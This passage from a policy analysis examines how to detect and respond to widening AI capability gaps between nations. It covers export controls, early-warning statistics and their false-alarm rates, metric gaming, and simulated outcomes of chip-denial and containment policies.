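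Export controls are a larger shock but a worse test. The United States tightened them several times, partly because China was catching up, so the gap itself influenced the controls. The size of the shock is also uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after it is sold, detect diversion through third countries or stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power.

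The controls may also have changed how the follower catches up. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. Chinese research also shifted toward methods that need less compute. These are associations, but if the controls caused the shift, the gap's later path reflects a new lambda as well as the original shock.

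The delays to Nvidia's Blackwell racks would make a cleaner test, but a researcher would need each buyer's delivery records, which companies don't publish.

### Warnings from slower recovery

Warning signs of a shift may appear before lambda turns positive. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes signs that may appear in many systems, from lakes to financial markets, as they approach a tipping point. As the force that restores a system weakens, the system recovers from disturbances more slowly. New shocks then arrive before the old ones have faded, so the fluctuations grow.

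A gap should behave this way as lambda rises toward zero. The standard deviation of its fluctuations is the standard deviation of a year's shocks divided by the square root of twice the absolute value of lambda. The table assumes that a year's shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Lambda | Half-life of a disturbance | Left after one year | Typical fluctuation in the log gap |
|---|---|---|---|
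| -0.4 | 1.7 years | 67% | 0.11 |
| -0.1 | 6.9 years | 90% | 0.22 |
| -0.02 | 35 years | 98% | 0.50 |

The fluctuations grow slowly, however. At a lambda of -0.02, their variance takes 17 years to get halfway to its new level. If AI took over AI research within two years, lambda could go from -0.4 to above zero with hardly any warning of this kind.

The signals have worked in at least one large experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how ecologists gradually added predators to a lake over three years until its food web changed. Warnings appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the ecologists knew what they were changing and could compare the lake with an untouched one nearby.

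The signals are much less reliable without those advantages. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, fitted a stable model and a deteriorating one to three data sets, then simulated 500 series from each model. They tested how well rising variance distinguished the stable series from the deteriorating ones, and compared it with a method based on which model fits better.

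| Data | Readings | Crashes detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Same: model fit | False alarms when detecting 90% of crashes: variance | Same: model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance did no better than chance on the water-flea and ice-core data at the stricter setting. Fitting a model worked perfectly with 121 readings but missed two-thirds of crashes with 16 readings.

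Tests on real disasters can overstate how reliable the warning signals are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), simulated systems that had collapsed by chance often showed the usual signals. Someone who studies only collapses will mistake such patterns for successful predictions. *Early warning signals* (2013) adds that false alarms and missed events also occur when a system lacks the kind of tipping point the method assumes.

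*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in honeybee colonies. In a simulated colony approaching collapse, one year of data gave no lasting signal at any sampling rate, and a clear signal took about four years. The study also examined ten real hives, five of which had mites and later collapsed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rising variance scored 0.32 or 0.53, depending on the data, and average temperature did best, at 0.57 or 0.66.

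AI data series are too short for these methods. Epoch AI's series on who owns compute covers eight quarters, and its frontier scores go back less than four years. There is also no second AI industry to use as a control. Comparing many pairs of developers would give more series, but developers share suppliers, ideas and customers, so one event can move all the series.

### When people respond to the measurement

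An indicator can become less reliable once people act on it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) relates this to Campbell's law, which holds that using a measure to make decisions encourages people to distort it. The paper also cites the Lucas critique, a warning from economics that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another.

If a government announced that it would act when followers fell more than six months behind, a leader could respond by releasing its best model three months late. This would cut the publicly measured lag by three months without changing anyone's ability.

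Private tests are harder to target, and open models already show a longer lag on them than on public tests. But keeping a test private doesn't always make it more accurate. Dave and colleagues simulated six AI developers competing for 51 groups of customers. Hiding the benchmarks' questions and scoring weights brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. They present this result as a hypothesis to test on real data.

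Secrecy can also create a false trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that export controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, and estimates that its data cover between 10 and 20 percent of China's computing performance. It finds that secrecy has had limited effects on its coverage so far, but if coverage of Chinese systems fell from 20 to 10 percent while coverage of American systems stayed the same, the measured ratio of American to Chinese performance would double. The log gap would grow by 0.69 even if the real ratio had not changed.

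### What late action achieved in RAND's simulations

Sytsma tried to estimate the harm done by waiting for better evidence. He took the 2,024 simulated runs that ended in a hundredfold income gap and restarted each one when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The follower then applied one of two sets of measures for the rest of the twenty years.

"Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts beta and mu by 20 percent, raises tau by 40 percent, and lowers lambda_x by 0.04 and lambda_h by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell its AI. At medium strength, it cuts rho by 20 percent and beta by 10 percent, and lowers lambda_z by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

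| Measures | Hundredfold gaps averted without self-reinforcing technology | Averted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| Denial, medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Denial, strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Containment, weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Containment, medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| Containment, strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

"Averted" means only that the gap was below a hundredfold in year twenty. When medium denial failed to avert the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by an average of 4.9 years without self-reinforcing technology and 0.9 years with it. Since nearly all the runs had self-reinforcing technology, medium denial averted about 9 percent of hundredfold gaps overall.

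The result for self-reinforcing technology is poor largely because the assumed measures are weak. Lambda_x could be as high as 0.50, and medium denial subtracts only 0.04, so any value above 0.04 stays positive and the technology gap keeps widening on its own. The experiment doesn't show that a stronger policy would fail, though it is hard to say what policy could subtract 0.3.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial averted about 25 percent of hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. In the runs without it, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points. Force mattered a great deal in those runs, since moving from weak to strong denial at the fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

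The time available also depends on lambda. In the one-gap equation, a lead takes 7.5 years to grow from fivefold to a hundredfold at a lambda of +0.14, but only 2.1 years at +0.5. Two years would provide about eight quarterly readings, fewer than the twelve that gave a misleading estimate of persistence, so a government that waited for statistical proof would probably get it too late.

The United States leads and is using its current export controls against a follower, so they are not an example of these measures. In Sytsma's model, such controls would be more likely to widen the gap.

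### What a false alarm costs

The experiment can't show how often governments would act unnecessarily, because it includes only runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. Boettiger and Hastings found the same weakness in studies of past collapses. Some stabilizing runs may pass a fivefold gap for a while, and a follower using a fivefold rule would then act against a lead that was going to fade anyway. If the outside advantages in technology and deployment were both at their maximum of 1 a year, they could lift the leader's income to more than seven times the follower's within a year, before allowing for erosion.

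False alarms can outnumber correct detections when runaway divergence is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 large leads are running away. On Boettiger and Hastings's simulated data, a variance test set to detect 90 percent of crashes gives false alarms in 49 percent of stable cases. At those rates, it would detect nine of the ten runaway leads but also raise 44 false alarms. Their model-fitting method, limited to a 5 percent false alarm rate, would raise four or five false alarms but detect only six of the ten.

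A false alarm would do damage if it led to strong measures. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access during the June 2026 suspension without warning or any contractual remedy. They argue that this showed other countries the risk of depending on foreign AI. The measured harm to coding was small, but the developers Hua studied could switch to Opus 4.8. A longer or wider ban might have left no good substitute.

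Restrictions can also strengthen their target. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. If a stabilizing regime depends on rivals copying each other, barriers between them could make it harder for laggards to catch up and help cause the divergence they were meant to prevent.

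The case for acting depends on how likely the danger is and whether the measures would work. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a lead will grow to a hundredfold gap. By Sytsma's success rates, medium denial at the fivefold point would reduce that chance by 13.5 percentage points without self-reinforcing technology, but by only 1.2 points with it. Denial is therefore worthwhile only if its downsides amount to less than 13.5 percent of the harm from a hundredfold gap in the first case, or 1.2 percent in the second. This makes late denial hardest to justify when technology is self-reinforcing, which is the case people fear most.

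Boettiger and Hastings warn that conventional statistical tests treat a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. A government can instead set a different evidence threshold for each response. Requiring companies to report their compute and research speed-ups imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, so weak evidence is enough. Cutting off access to chips or models needs stronger evidence and preparation, including a way to keep existing users supplied.
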